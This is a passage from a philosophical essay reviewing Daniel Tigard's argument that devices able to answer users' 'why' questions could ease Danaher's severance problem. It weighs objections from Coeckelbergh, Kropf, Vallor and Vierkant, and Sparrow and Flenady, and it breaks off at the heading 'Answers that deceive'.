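# Daniel Tigard on Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem

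## What is the severance problem, and what does it have to do with responsibility?

Daniel W. Tigard is a philosopher at the University of San Diego who writes about moral responsibility in medicine and technology. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), a paper from his time at the Technical University of Munich, he asks how people can stay connected to a world in which machines do more and more on their behalf. The worry is that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens, and that a good life needs this link. Tigard takes this worry and its name, the severance problem, from John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at Galway in Ireland. Tigard suggests building some devices so that they can recognise when a person wants an answer, and give one. The reason an answer might help someone whose actions have stopped mattering comes from a second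 debate, about who is responsible for what machines do.

### Danaher's argument

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, is glad to see work automated. He thinks that work is bad for most people most of the time and that societies should hasten its end. What troubles him is the automation of life more generally. His severance argument, which Tigard quotes from page 102 of the book, has two premises and a conclusion:

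1. People can live flourishing and meaningful lives only if what they do has a significant connection to what happens, both to them and around them.
2. The wide availability of automating technologies severs this connection.
3. So the wide availability of automating technologies undermines people's capacity to live such lives.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The open question is how well Danaher supports them.

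For the first premise, Danaher says that people need to be able to achieve things, not just enjoy themselves passively. He uses the philosopher Gwen Bradford's definition of an achievement as "a difficult process which culminates competently in a product". Tying one's shoes is not an achievement for most adults because it is too easy, and winning a lottery is not one because it doesn't depend on the winner's competence. Since many achievements, such as finishing a marathon, leave no object behind, Danaher reads "product" broadly enough to include outcomes. Tigard agrees with this reading.

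Danaher later developed the idea with the philosopher Sven Nyholm in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020). They say the size of an achievement depends on four variables: the value of the output, the agent's causal contribution to it (luck doesn't count), the agent's effort, time and stress, and how voluntarily the agent acted. On this account, a legal secretary whose only job is to staple papers together achieves little, however useful the firm's work may be, because the secretary's part in it is trivial.

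Danaher and Nyholm also make a weaker claim than the first premise. They allow that people might flourish without achievement, and claim only that a life is poorer without it than with it. This is much easier to believe than the claim that a good life *must* contain a significant connection between action and outcome. An appeal to achievement also seems unable to support much more than this.

Danaher supports the second premise with many examples, several of which he gave in a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (2020). In the nineteenth century most workers in the United States and in most European economies farmed; now fewer than one in twenty do. Algorithms probably execute more than half of all trades on financial markets. Researchers at Aberystwyth in Wales built two robots, Adam and Eve, that generate hypotheses and run experiments to test them. But Danaher told Carroll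 that machines tend to take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people have often moved on to other tasks. So "severs" is a strong word for these examples, which show a connection weakening in one activity after another.

A person can keep a job and still lose most of what made it an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a car factory in which a learning algorithm does the creative work of choosing the best design, and human workers then build the car. Their real example is the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and announced his retirement in November 2019. He said he would not be at the top even if he became the number one. His case is not quite a severed link between action and outcome, because he could still play and beat other people, but winning had stopped seeming worthwhile. An essayist in Life & Letters (2026), a University of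 Texas magazine, similarly dreads a world in which machines do all of mathematics, and says the dread would be the same whether this took two years or two hundred.

Not everyone accepts that people need to bring things about themselves. Danaher had made an earlier version of the argument in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), where he worried that machines would discover the truths and solve the moral problems, such as how to distribute scarce resources fairly, leaving people with art, games and hobbies. Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, replied that an achievement can add meaning to other people's lives as well as to the life of the person responsible for it. A wonderful book can make its reader's life more meaningful as well as its writer's, and he sees no reason why the achievements of machines could not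 do the same. He added that most people never solve one of humanity's pressing problems, and their lives can still be meaningful.

This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks achievement is the only source of meaning. It is less effective against the weaker claim that people who achieve nothing are missing something. Tigard stays out of the dispute. He grants that severance is a threat worth reducing and asks how to reduce it.

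### Borgmann's device paradigm

Tigard traces the severance problem to the device paradigm, which Albert Borgmann described in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). A device in Borgmann's sense supplies some good, such as a hot meal, and frees its user from the work that used to come with it. This is tempting because cooking meals and repairing belongings are burdens, but they are also ways of dealing with the world and learning how it works. Borgmann thought that people who give them up move "from engagement to diversion" and come to feel loss, sorrow and a sense of having betrayed their own traditions and aspirations.

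Borgmann did not object to technology that relieves real hardship. In a 2003 interview, which The New Atlantis quotes, he said that the trouble begins when technology goes further and frees people from "burdens that we should not want to be rid of". His complaint is broader than Danaher's in one respect. The severance argument, which draws support from the idea of achievement, concerns what people bring about, while Borgmann also objected that people stop understanding the things around them. Tigard emphasizes this second concern.

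### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine hurts someone, people trace the fault to whoever designed, owned or controlled it, since those people determined how it would behave. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this doesn't work for machines that learn from experience, because nobody programmed the particular behaviour that did the harm, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm and nobody seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Matthias presented this as a dilemma. Either people use learning machines and resign themselves to some harms for which nobody can be held responsible, or they reject the machines and lose the conveniences.

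The responsibility gap and the severance problem have a common root. People normally deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and some idea it was coming, and much the same is true of credit. Danaher and Nyholm therefore treat the loss of achievement as the inverse of the responsibility gap. In their imaginary car factory, the workers cannot take credit if the design wins prizes, and it would be unfair to blame them if it turned out to be dangerous.

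There is more to responsibility than credit and blame, however. Tigard begins with what P. F. Strawson, in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", called the reactive attitudes: resentment, gratitude and the other responses by which people hold one another responsible. Someone whose friend has been careless feels let down and says so, hoping for an apology and for better behaviour next time. From David Shoemaker and Gary Watson, two philosophers of responsibility, Tigard takes the idea that such responses come in different kinds. (Shoemaker supervised his doctorate, according to Brandeis University's *Alumni Spotlight*.) The kinds differ in what people are judging:

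- **Attributability** is about character. People credit an act to someone because it expresses what that person is like.
- **Accountability** is about regard for others. People blame, punish or praise someone for how much or how little regard he or she showed.
- **Answerability** is about judgement. People ask someone for the reasons behind an act, including what Shoemaker calls "instead of" reasons, the reasons for doing this and not something else.

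In most situations, all of these point to the same person. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, gives a case that helps to separate them. Susan, a recruiter for a large company, has many applications to review and little time, so she uses software that ranks the candidates and recommends a few. She knows roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or treats a candidate's stated commitment to diversity. Suppose she follows the recommendation and a rejected applicant complains.

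Zeiser would say that the decision was only partly Susan's, because it reflects values that she never saw or endorsed, and so her attributability is weak. Her answerability is also weak, since she cannot tell the applicant why someone else got the job. But she may well still be accountable. If it was negligent to rely on a tool that she did not understand, she deserves blame for that.

Philosophers disagree about whether these are separate kinds of responsibility. Smith, whom Zeiser mentions, thinks answerability is the only kind. For Tigard's purposes it is enough that the questions can have different answers, as they do in Susan's case. He then sets two of the kinds aside. When technology does harm, he thinks, very often nobody deserves punishment, so there is nobody to hold accountable. Attributability doesn't fit either, because it is hard to believe that a machine's behaviour expresses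 its character. That leaves answerability. Tigard doesn't claim that machines have it in the full human sense, and he thinks there are often good reasons to hold the people behind them responsible.

### From the gap to what people lose

Tigard had already taken a side in the debate that Matthias began. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he rejected the assumption, shared by pessimists and optimists, that technology opens a responsibility gap at all. Danaher summarises the reasoning. If people can trace what a machine did to some human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not an appropriate target for blame either, then the demand that somebody be responsible was misplaced, so there is still no gap.

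He also argued that existing practices can cope, since people can take measures against designers, programmers and users after the fact, or try to improve how the machine behaves in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025), a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, fairly objects to the second approach because debugging a faulty network does nothing about the risk that developers will release unsafe products. *Find the Gap* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It agrees with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, but finds no clear account in his work of what justifies them.

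In the 2021 paper, Tigard sets aside whether the gap exists and asks what people lose when machines cannot answer them. A reader could accept the entire 2020 argument and still think that people lose something. For example, the applicant whom Susan rejected might be satisfied that nobody wronged her, or she might know exactly whom to blame, but either way she still wouldn't know why she didn't get the job.

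### Tigard's two changes to the problem

Danaher's first premise is about *significant* connections, and he gives examples such as scientific discovery of what might be lost. Tigard thinks automation cuts mundane connections as well. Before smartphones, people had to know or work out their route, go to a shop to buy things, and remember phone numbers and birthdays. Now they press a button or speak a command and can largely sit back while the technology does the rest. Tigard describes the result as a feeling of loss or sorrow, or perhaps only "a subtle sense of disengagement from reality".

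By extending the problem in this way, Tigard gives up part of Danaher's argument for it. Achievements in Bradford's sense must be difficult, so remembering a friend's birthday doesn't count as one. If something valuable is lost when the phone does the remembering, it must be something else, perhaps the attention paid to the friend or the engagement that Borgmann prized. Tigard says that these small connections also affect whether people flourish and find meaning. To show this, he turns to what happens when people want to know why a device did something and cannot find out.

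His other change is to count this ignorance as a form of severance. Many programs produce their outputs in ways that even their designers cannot follow. Tigard cites Joshua Kroll and colleagues, scholars of law and computing, who point out that some learning systems can update themselves after every decision, so even someone with the source code and all the data could not predict what they will do. When such a system denies someone a loan, a job or parole, there may be nobody who can explain why.

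Danaher knew about this problem but listed it separately from the loss of achievement. His summary of *Automation and Utopia* gives five threats: automating technologies block achievement, make the world more opaque, monopolise attention, manipulate people, and turn them into passive recipients of whatever the machines provide. Tigard treats opacity as a form of severance, which changes the meaning of "connection". In Danaher's argument the connection is missing because the machine does the thing instead of the person, whereas in Tigard's version the person's actions may have had a real effect. A driver's past trips may be why her phone picked tonight's route, but she cannot tell whether they were, or which of them mattered. An answer from the phone would tell her this, though it might not make up for no longer finding the way herself. Tigard also accepts that some people will not notice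 any severance, and that others will notice it and not care.

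## What does Tigard propose, and how does his argument run?

For people who notice the loss and do care about it, Tigard offers a short argument in four steps:

1. Some devices sever people from the world because they give no answers about why they behaved as they did.
2. People's demands for answers are, in most cases, psychologically important and worth satisfying.
3. Designers could make some devices able to satisfy these demands.
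4. Such devices would be less likely to sever people from the world.

Tigard draws a modest conclusion. He allows that people could stop using devices that give no answers, and he says that making technology more answerable "might solve some problems, even if it creates others". The second step of his argument needs the most defence. Many things go unexplained without leaving anyone worse off, and even when people want to know why something happened, it isn't obvious that they need to hear it from the thing that did it.

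Tigard thinks these demands are worth satisfying for two reasons. Answers help people understand what happens around them and what part they played in it, and the exchange of question and answer is valuable in itself. Without the second reason, he would have little case for devices that answer, since a good manual or a helpline might provide that understanding.

### Responsibility as a conversation

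Tigard takes his picture of the exchange from Michael McKenna, who compares holding someone responsible to having a conversation. In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, McKenna (2019) gives the example of two friends, Leslie and Daphne, who meet for coffee. Leslie makes what Daphne takes to be a racist remark about Hispanics. McKenna calls this first stage the moral contribution, an act that has meaning because it seems to show how much regard Leslie has for others. At the second stage, moral address, Daphne is indignant and leaves Leslie out of their usual lunch with a Hispanic friend. At the third, moral account, Leslie can apologise, make an excuse, or defiantly admit what she did.

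In Tigard's version, the second stage is a demand for an answer and the third is the answer. This is a significant change from McKenna, whose second stage is blame and who wants to explain how blame can fit what someone did. Tigard has already set blame aside and keeps only the order of events: someone acts, the person affected asks about it, and the one who acted replies.

The change protects Tigard from an objection in Cogley's (2013) review, *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*. Cogley doubts that the comparison with conversation can explain when resentment is appropriate. It makes sense to ask someone the time in almost any conversation, but resentment is appropriate only when someone has done wrong. Tigard needs only the question "why did you do that?", which is appropriate whenever somebody is puzzled.

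He has more trouble with McKenna's requirement that every party be competent at all three stages, which Russell (2017) explains in a later review of the same book. A speaker who couldn't understand replies would not fully grasp what she herself was saying, and McKenna thinks someone who couldn't understand blame, or direct it at others, would likewise not grasp the significance of her own acts. Cogley's example is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who strokes a woman's hair and cannot understand why she screams. A music app understands far less than Lennie, so by McKenna's standard a person and an app cannot have this kind of conversation.

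Tigard wants a technological "analog" of the human exchange, and he thinks people can have meaningful interactions with things that are not moral agents, including inanimate objects. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us how much of the value of the human exchange carries over. His argument here is mostly about what happens when there is no exchange. People are left not knowing why something happened to them. And because devices are supposed to do what their users want, a user may suspect that she contributed to a strange result without knowing what she did.

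### Should a human answer instead?

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, also thinks that people affected by AI deserve answers, but he wants the answers to come from humans. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), he starts from two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, which go back to Aristotle. He objects that both concern the agent and leave out the patient, the person affected by the action, who may ask why it happened. Tigard agrees, and adds that when a child or a psychopath causes harm knowingly and deliberately, it can still be unclear in what way, or to whom, he or she is responsible.

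Coeckelbergh uses this point to give a second justification for making AI explainable. A judge might rely on software to estimate whether someone will reoffend, but be unable to say why it recommends a longer sentence. She then fails as an agent, because in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing. She also fails the person she sentences, who can rightfully ask her for an explanation. On this view, any explanation the software provides is useful as material for the judge's own answer.

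Coeckelbergh assumes for the sake of argument that AI lacks freedom and consciousness and therefore cannot be responsible. He also assumes that only humans can really give reasons, and concludes that "humans should get this task". He thinks this makes the task more manageable, because people explaining something to each other select what the other person wants and needs to know instead of reciting the complete chain of causes. A machine may not understand the social situation well enough to make that selection. But the humans will need systems transparent enough for them to give explanations, and they must be willing and able to imagine what those affected might ask. In high-frequency trading and some military uses, people can only ask "Why?" when it is too late, and Coeckelbergh thinks societies should consider whether to allow so much automation there.

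Tigard accepts that machines cannot give reasons in the human sense. But he argues that Coeckelbergh abandons his own best idea, that responsibility is a relation between the one who acted and the one affected. If it is, the answer should come from the one who acted. Coeckelbergh instead looks for a proxy to answer on the machine's behalf, and so loses the direct exchange that made the relation valuable.

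I doubt Coeckelbergh would accept the word "proxy", because the judge in his example passed the sentence herself and used the software as an instrument. A defendant who wants a direct exchange with whoever made the decision should therefore talk to her. Tigard's reply works much better for a music app. Nobody at the company picked tonight's song for this listener, and she has no practical way of reaching the people who built the system, so if the app doesn't answer her, probably nobody will.

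Tigard gives a similar reason for making the device his target. He says that systems, devices and apps "are what increasingly occupy our everyday lives", rather than the developers and lawmakers behind them. He still sees good reasons to hold those people responsible, and thinks it can even be right for someone to take responsibility when they would otherwise be free of blame. But he doesn't want to settle for answers from humans alone.

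Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, goes further than Tigard. He imagines a robot, NAO, that moderates a group discussion in a nursing home and reveals private things about a resident called Tom. Kropf argues that Tom can demand an explanation from NAO, just as he could from another resident who had done this, because NAO affected his interests in the same way and the demand doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to upset him. Kropf doesn't think the robot is accountable, because it cannot feel remorse or meaningfully accept a sanction. But an explanation can cite the programmed and learned decision structures that make it do one thing rather than another, which he calls "functional equivalents of reasons". He says that putting Tom's question only to the designers would neglect what the robot itself contributed.

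Tom may well want to know what the robot contributed, but that doesn't mean he has to hear it from the robot. A nurse with access to its records might tell him just as well. One of Kropf's sample answers, "I didn't mean to make you angry", is also odd. It gives Tom no information about the robot's decision structures, and it sounds like a report of intentions that, on Kropf's own account, the robot may not have. Kropf admits that current robots can be sincere only in the minimal sense that what they say reliably reflects their internal processes. Tigard's position is easier to defend here because he doesn't credit machines with reasons in the human sense, and asks only whether their answers could be useful to people.

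### What an answerable device would need

Tigard defines technological answerability as a capacity to recognise human demands for answers and to respond accordingly. He names the main components without giving a full technical specification. Cameras and microphones would pick up the demand. A neural network or other learning model would improve, with training, at identifying what the user wants and responding appropriately. The device would then answer by voice, as Apple's Siri does, or on a screen. He adds that AI systems were already getting better at recognising emotions such as anger, joy and sorrow. This would presumably help, since people don't always phrase a demand for an answer as a question.

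None of these components determines why the device did what it did. A device could detect the question, recognise it and reply fluently without any information about what caused its action. Tigard seems to take this information for granted, because in his examples the device responds with what he calls "the relevant causal information". Building such a device would require another component to supply that information.

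### Answers and explanations

Tigard insists that he wants answers from devices, not necessarily more technical explanations. Engineers had been working on technical explanations for years under the name of explainable AI. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 contributions to that field and proposed that an AI system is explainable to a given audience if it supplies details or reasons that let those people see easily how it works. The definition includes the audience because what is clear to one person may not be clear to another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure objectively whether somebody has understood. Engineers can count the parameters they remove when they simplify a model, but they have no comparable way to score an explanation in ordinary language.

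Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give a philosophical account of the same problem in *What is Interpretability?*, where they separate explanation from understanding. They argue that neural networks are already explainable in the same way as other scientific phenomena. Someone could explain a network that classifies mammograms by describing the input image, the signals between the nodes and the resulting classification. This explanation is harder to understand when the network is more complex, but it is still an explanation.

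They think people usually need an interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. If an explanation mentions a variable *v* that means nothing to the reader, an interpreter might replace it with "radiologically white tissue". The interpreter might instead leave out most of the network's workings and explain only how it classified one patient.

Tigard complains that both approaches still concentrate on the system and on what people can get out of it. This is a little unfair to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who made the audience central to their definition. But they do judge an explanation by whether it makes the system's functioning clear, whereas Tigard judges an answer by whether it satisfies the person who asked, which it can sometimes do without saying anything about how the system functions.

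His example is a friend who chews with his mouth open. Someone asks him why he always does it, and he says, "Because I need to breathe while eating." This may be accurate, but it's either a joke or slightly rude. "Sorry, I have a cold" would be a better reply. The person asking wanted him to acknowledge what he was doing, and perhaps to stop, rather than give a general explanation of chewing.

Tigard counts many kinds of response as answers, including explanations. An *ex ante* explanation tells the user how the designers set up the system in general. Suppose they made a self-driving car to save fuel above all else. If its owner asks why the engine shuts off at red lights, or why other cars accelerate faster, the car can tell her about this design choice. An *ex post* explanation covers one particular decision, for example by identifying which facts about a loan applicant affected the outcome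 and whether any were irrelevant. Tigard also counts the replies that people give at McKenna's third stage: excuses, justifications and simple acknowledgements that something happened or shouldn't have happened.

### The music app and the care assistant

Tigard describes two imaginary devices in more detail. The first is a music app on his phone. It starts playing a record by a band he has never heard of, and he loves it. He says, "Tell me why this new music was recommended." The app might reply that he seemed to like similar music in the past, or that the record label paid for a sponsorship aimed at listeners like him. It would not describe the path of a signal through a neural network, because he has no use for that.

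Nothing has gone wrong in this case, and Tigard isn't blaming anyone. The first reply adds little, since Netflix, as he notes, already labels some recommendations "Because you watched". The second is more interesting because he couldn't have guessed it, and it might change what he thinks of the recommendation. It is also a fact about a business deal, and research on explaining neural networks wouldn't reveal it if the company kept it out of the app's reach, so people still decide what the device can tell him.

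In the second case, an elderly woman with a robotic assistant notices that her lights have dimmed and asks why. The assistant replies, "You sleep better when nighttime conditions are initiated at 19:00." This is a justification, since it gives the purpose of dimming the lights and implies that the purpose is good. The reply doesn't show whether the assistant worked this out from her own sleep or applied a general rule about old people. She could ask that next, and Tigard expects such devices to take further questions as far as the technology allows.

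She might also disagree, because she likes to read in the evening. Tigard says that a demand for an answer often comes with a wish for things to go differently next time, and that devices which learn could adapt to the user's preferences. If the assistant leaves the lights on tomorrow because of what she told it, that restores the connection between what she does and what happens around her, which the severance argument was about. This seems to me the most convincing use of his proposal. But most of the benefit comes from her power to change the lighting, which an ordinary light switch would also give her. The assistant's answer adds a reason to think twice before she uses that power.

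### How far the proposal goes

Tigard restricts the proposal to devices that individuals use directly and regularly, such as robotic assistants and personal AI programs. This leaves out many of the systems he used to introduce the problem. Someone who is refused a loan or parole doesn't usually own the software behind the decision and may never interact with it. She would have to ask the bank or the parole board, and so deal with the humans Coeckelbergh had in mind. Tigard does mention the loan as a case where people can demand an *ex post* explanation, but he targets devices because people live with them every day, and that reason doesn't apply to loan software.

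Tigard claims only that if people value direct exchanges of this kind, they may have reason to build the capacity for them into some systems. He does not claim that anyone ought to do so. He thinks that machines cannot copy human answerability, which belongs to moral agents, and that people probably shouldn't try to make them do so, partly because such machines might deceive people or make them unhealthily dependent. People already adjust to those who lack some of the usual capacities. They don't hold children responsible as they do adults, for example, but still find ways to understand them and get along with them. Tigard suggests that people could do something similar with machines. He sets aside whether machines should have rights or any other moral status.

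How satisfying an answer is will also depend on the user, the device and the situation. Tigard expects some users to find an explanation of how a product works too superficial to connect them with anything. He therefore wants researchers to measure what answerability does for different kinds of users, and governments to add safeguards if the results show they are needed. This is sensible, but it means he has no direct evidence for the fourth step of his argument, the prediction that such devices would be less likely to sever people from the world.

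Tigard places answerability between two more drastic remedies. People could unplug, at least now and then, and rediscover tools and activities that don't involve a screen, but they would give up some efficiency, productivity and comfort. Or, as Danaher suggests, they could explore virtual worlds where they can develop skills and form relationships with other players. But somebody would have to create and regulate those worlds, and people would still have to live well outside them.

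Tigard's middle path requires much less change than unplugging or turning to virtual worlds, since people can keep their devices and live much as before, but it also leaves them with less to do. Someone who unplugs has to find her own way across town, and a player in a virtual world can get good at something difficult, while the owner of an answerable device may only learn why it did the job for her.

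## Can a machine's answer do what Tigard wants from it?

The listener achieves nothing by learning why his app played a song. He didn't discover the band or put any effort into the search. Danaher defended his first premise by appealing to achievement, so an answer looks like the wrong kind of remedy.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses when automation takes achievement out of work, none of which involves getting an explanation from a machine. Employers could emphasize the other things that give work meaning, such as autonomy and a sense of community. They could also keep a human touch on the final product or encourage more teamwork. Failing that, people could look for achievements outside work.

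One of their examples suggests why. An Amazon warehouse worker collects orders along a route planned by an algorithm, and she doesn't dare second-guess it because she might become less efficient and be reprimanded. Suppose she carried a device that could explain the choice of route. She would understand her shift better, but she would still follow the route, and her own contribution would be as small as before.

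A machine's answers can do more when people are free to act on them. A listener whose habits steer an app towards good music by luck has affected what he hears, but not deliberately. Once the app tells him which habits matter, he can steer it on purpose. This strengthens the connection between what he does and what he hears, which is probably the most that Tigard's wider notion of connection can recover. The gain is still small by Danaher and Nyholm's standards, since telling an app what one likes takes very little effort.

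### Tigard's reply to Danaher and Nyholm

In a 2021 reply to Danaher and Nyholm, Tigard accepts that automation threatens achievement at work and that policy should respond. But he denies that this creates "achievement gaps" comparable to responsibility gaps. Such a gap would exist, he says, only if it seemed fitting to praise someone for an achievement while there was nobody whom it was fitting to praise.

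Tigard goes through the kinds of automation that Danaher and Nyholm describe and argues that none of them produces an achievement with nobody to praise for it. If machines replace all the workers, there is nobody to praise, but there is no achievement either, because Danaher and Nyholm define achievement in terms of human effort and choice. If people still supervise or maintain the machines, anyone who finds it fitting to praise those people has someone to praise.

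Tigard imagines feeling grateful for a birthday greeting from a long-lost friend, then learning that the friend's digital calendar sent it automatically. There is nobody to thank, but once he knows this, thanks no longer seem fitting, so there is no gap. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter makes a different complaint about Danaher and Nyholm, that they leave it unclear whether they mean only that some achievement gaps may appear, or that automation reduces people's possibilities on balance.

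In his reply, Tigard says that losing achievements is not a failure of responsibility, and in the answerability paper he asks how to reduce a loss. These positions are consistent, but a distinction in the reply raises a problem for the answerability paper. Tigard says that a responsibility gap harms the person who wants to blame someone and finds nobody, while a loss of achievements harms the workers who would have achieved something. Danaher's severance argument is mostly about people like those workers, but an answer mainly helps someone who wants to know why something happened to her.

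Tigard's two papers are also in some tension over how seriously to take people's demands. In the reply, Tigard says that when people want someone to praise or blame and nobody is suitable, this probably reflects an excessive tendency to look for responsibility. In the answerability paper, he treats unmet demands for answers as psychologically important. A critic could say that wanting an explanation from a phone is just another excess. Tigard's best defence is that asking a question requires much less justification than blaming someone. This supports wanting the information, but not the claim that getting it by talking to the phone is valuable.

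The birthday greeting raises another difficulty, because the accurate answer reveals the severance without repairing it. Tigard learns exactly why the message arrived and presumably feels less connected to his friend than before, though he may be better off knowing.

### A machine has nothing at stake

In *Find the Gap*, the Edinburgh philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant agree with much of what Tigard says, including that it is worth looking for creative ways to make AI systems more answerable. But they object that he treats the exchange between the one who acted and the one affected as an exchange of information, and leaves out the fact that both are vulnerable.

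Vallor and Vierkant begin with people, who often don't know why they did something and invent reasons when asked. If we asked only to get accurate information, there would often be little point in asking people either. Vallor and Vierkant think the practice is justified because it also makes people more responsible in future. They compare responsibility to skill at mountain biking, which needs constant upkeep. Much of the motivation for that upkeep comes from other people's anger and hurt, but these motivate only someone who can feel shame or fear exclusion. A machine can't, so the person it harms is vulnerable to it without its being vulnerable to her. They call this asymmetry the vulnerability gap.

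Their main example is a clinician whose mistaken diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. Suppose even afterwards she cannot say why she misjudged the symptoms. She still has to answer to the patient, and she has a lot to lose, including her reputation, confidence and professional status. The patient's distress may make her more discerning next time, or lead her to check her guesses with a colleague more often.

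Now suppose the patient uploaded lab results to an automated system instead, and it made the same mistake. The medical professional involved never sees patients and only checks samples of the system's diagnoses. She belongs to a team of engineers and data scientists, none of whom has met this patient. It isn't clear which of them should answer, or whether any of them would think it was their job.

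In a final variation, a medic invented and built the system and is the only person who uses it. She may be just as unable to say why it went wrong, but she is obviously the one who must answer for it. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that when the team runs the system, the main problem is that the patient has nobody who accepted her trust and whom her response can affect, rather than a lack of knowledge or control. A device that explained its diagnosis would not give the patient such a person.

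Vallor and Vierkant therefore want the humans behind these systems to answer, and they count many things besides explanations as answers. An injured patient may want a sincere apology, a remedy or a reform, and have no interest in how the software works. People can owe answers like these without being to blame. If someone borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing driver scrape it, he has done nothing wrong, but he should still tell his friend what happened and help her report it to the police.

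Putting just any human in front of the person affected isn't enough. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who can do almost nothing for a stranded passenger except point to an app. The passenger has someone to be angry with, but both know the agent didn't cause the problem and can't fix it. Vallor and Vierkant admit they have a diagnosis but not yet a full solution.

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks plenty of people should answer. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him, and he owes the family an account of it.

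Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Its software mistook a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and sped up, and the owner had fitted tyres with poor grip on wet roads. Neither the software's mistake nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener says that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash, not for half of it, and so must any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. He calls this responsibility abundance, and thinks the difficulty is how to deal with it in practice. That difficulty is serious for the patient with the wrong diagnosis, who may not be able to get an answer from any of the dozen people who each owe her one. Kiener's condition applies only to harms, so it doesn't identify anyone for Tigard's music listener to ask.

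Tigard can accept nearly all of this. The misdiagnosed patient falls outside his proposal, which covers only devices that people live with every day. If such a device dims the lights too early, nobody needs to feel remorse. A device that learns could even provide a kind of reform by leaving the lights on the next day because its owner objected. Vallor and Vierkant themselves allow that machines might give limited answers that suit their capabilities.

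But this defence weakens his reason for wanting the device to answer. McKenna's model is a conversation between people who can hurt and disappoint each other. If answerable devices belong only where nobody needs to be vulnerable, their answers may lack much of what makes such a conversation valuable, leaving the user with useful information and perhaps a way to change what the device does.

### Can a machine give reasons?

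Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot tell people things in the way that people tell each other things. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who says that asserting something is an act by which the speaker commits to defending the claim and behaving accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running, doesn't grasp what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady add the common view that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. Since speakers must be responsible for their assertions, they conclude that machines cannot assert anything. They argue that this creates a testimony gap, and that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it.

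"Worthless" seems too strong, even on Sparrow and Flenady's own account. They borrow Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't understand the claim or stand behind it, but anyone who knows that it is reliable can infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like this, and can be used like the readings of a measuring instrument. A person can observe a machine over time, conclude that it is reliable and form beliefs on that basis without a complete explanation of how it works, but she is then responsible for those beliefs.

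They also say that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured, but cannot stop at a red light or bear responsibility for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to depend on the point about responsibility. This makes it harder to refute by building better machines, because a machine could become much more capable without becoming something people can hold to its word.

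Tigard could reply that an instrument is all he needs. A thermometer doesn't assert anything, and people still learn the temperature from it. But a device's explanations of itself are harder to check than a temperature. The woman with the robotic assistant can find out whether she sleeps better when the lights go down at 19:00. That doesn't tell her whether they went down because of her sleep, since a setting that saves electricity might have dimmed them at the same time. Somebody with access to the system would have to vouch for its explanations, and knowing that it usually chooses the right lighting wouldn't be enough.

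Kropf approaches the question from the side of the person who asks. He sets out seven premises, which he describes as a framework for thinking about demands for explanation and not as a deductive proof. Three of them do most of the work when he turns to care robots:

- An actor is answerable insofar as others are justified in demanding an explanation for what it did and what resulted.
- The explanation they demand is about the actor's own reasons, not the full causal story.
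- How far the actor then deserves praise or blame depends on the moral quality of the explanation.

The other premises add details. One is that a demand is justified if the action affected someone's interests, as the robot NAO's disclosures affected Tom's.

Kropf disputes the view that only something with intentions can be answerable, using a case in which a robot bumps into a nurse, Ben, who then bumps into a patient, Eva, causing her to spill hot coffee and hurt herself. Eva didn't see the robot. She can reasonably ask Ben for an explanation even though he didn't mean to bump into her, and she may need his answer to find that out. This is right about Ben, but Ben can have intentions. The case shows that people can be answerable for things they didn't intend, but it doesn't show that something without intentions can be answerable.

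Kropf thinks that a robot's decision structures can stand in for reasons, but that its explanations fall short in moral quality. An explanation has the right moral quality only if it is sincere and reflects standards that others could broadly accept. A resident who says she hurts people because it is fun may be sincere, but her explanation does not reflect such standards. A robot's explanation can reflect them, because its designers build in constraints on what it may do. But a robot has no moral commitments to express, so the closest it can come to sincerity is reliable reporting. Kropf concludes that people can treat care robots as answerable, within limits, even though current robots are not fully sincere.

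Kropf agrees with Sparrow and Flenady that a machine does not stand behind its words as a person can. He thinks this makes a robot's answers worse, while they think it means that the robot has not testified at all.

Tigard doesn't have to settle this, but he does need reliable reporting. An answer that doesn't reflect what happened inside the device cannot help anyone understand why it acted. In this respect, the parrot is a better model for him than the friend who apologises for chewing with his mouth open.

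### Answers that deceive

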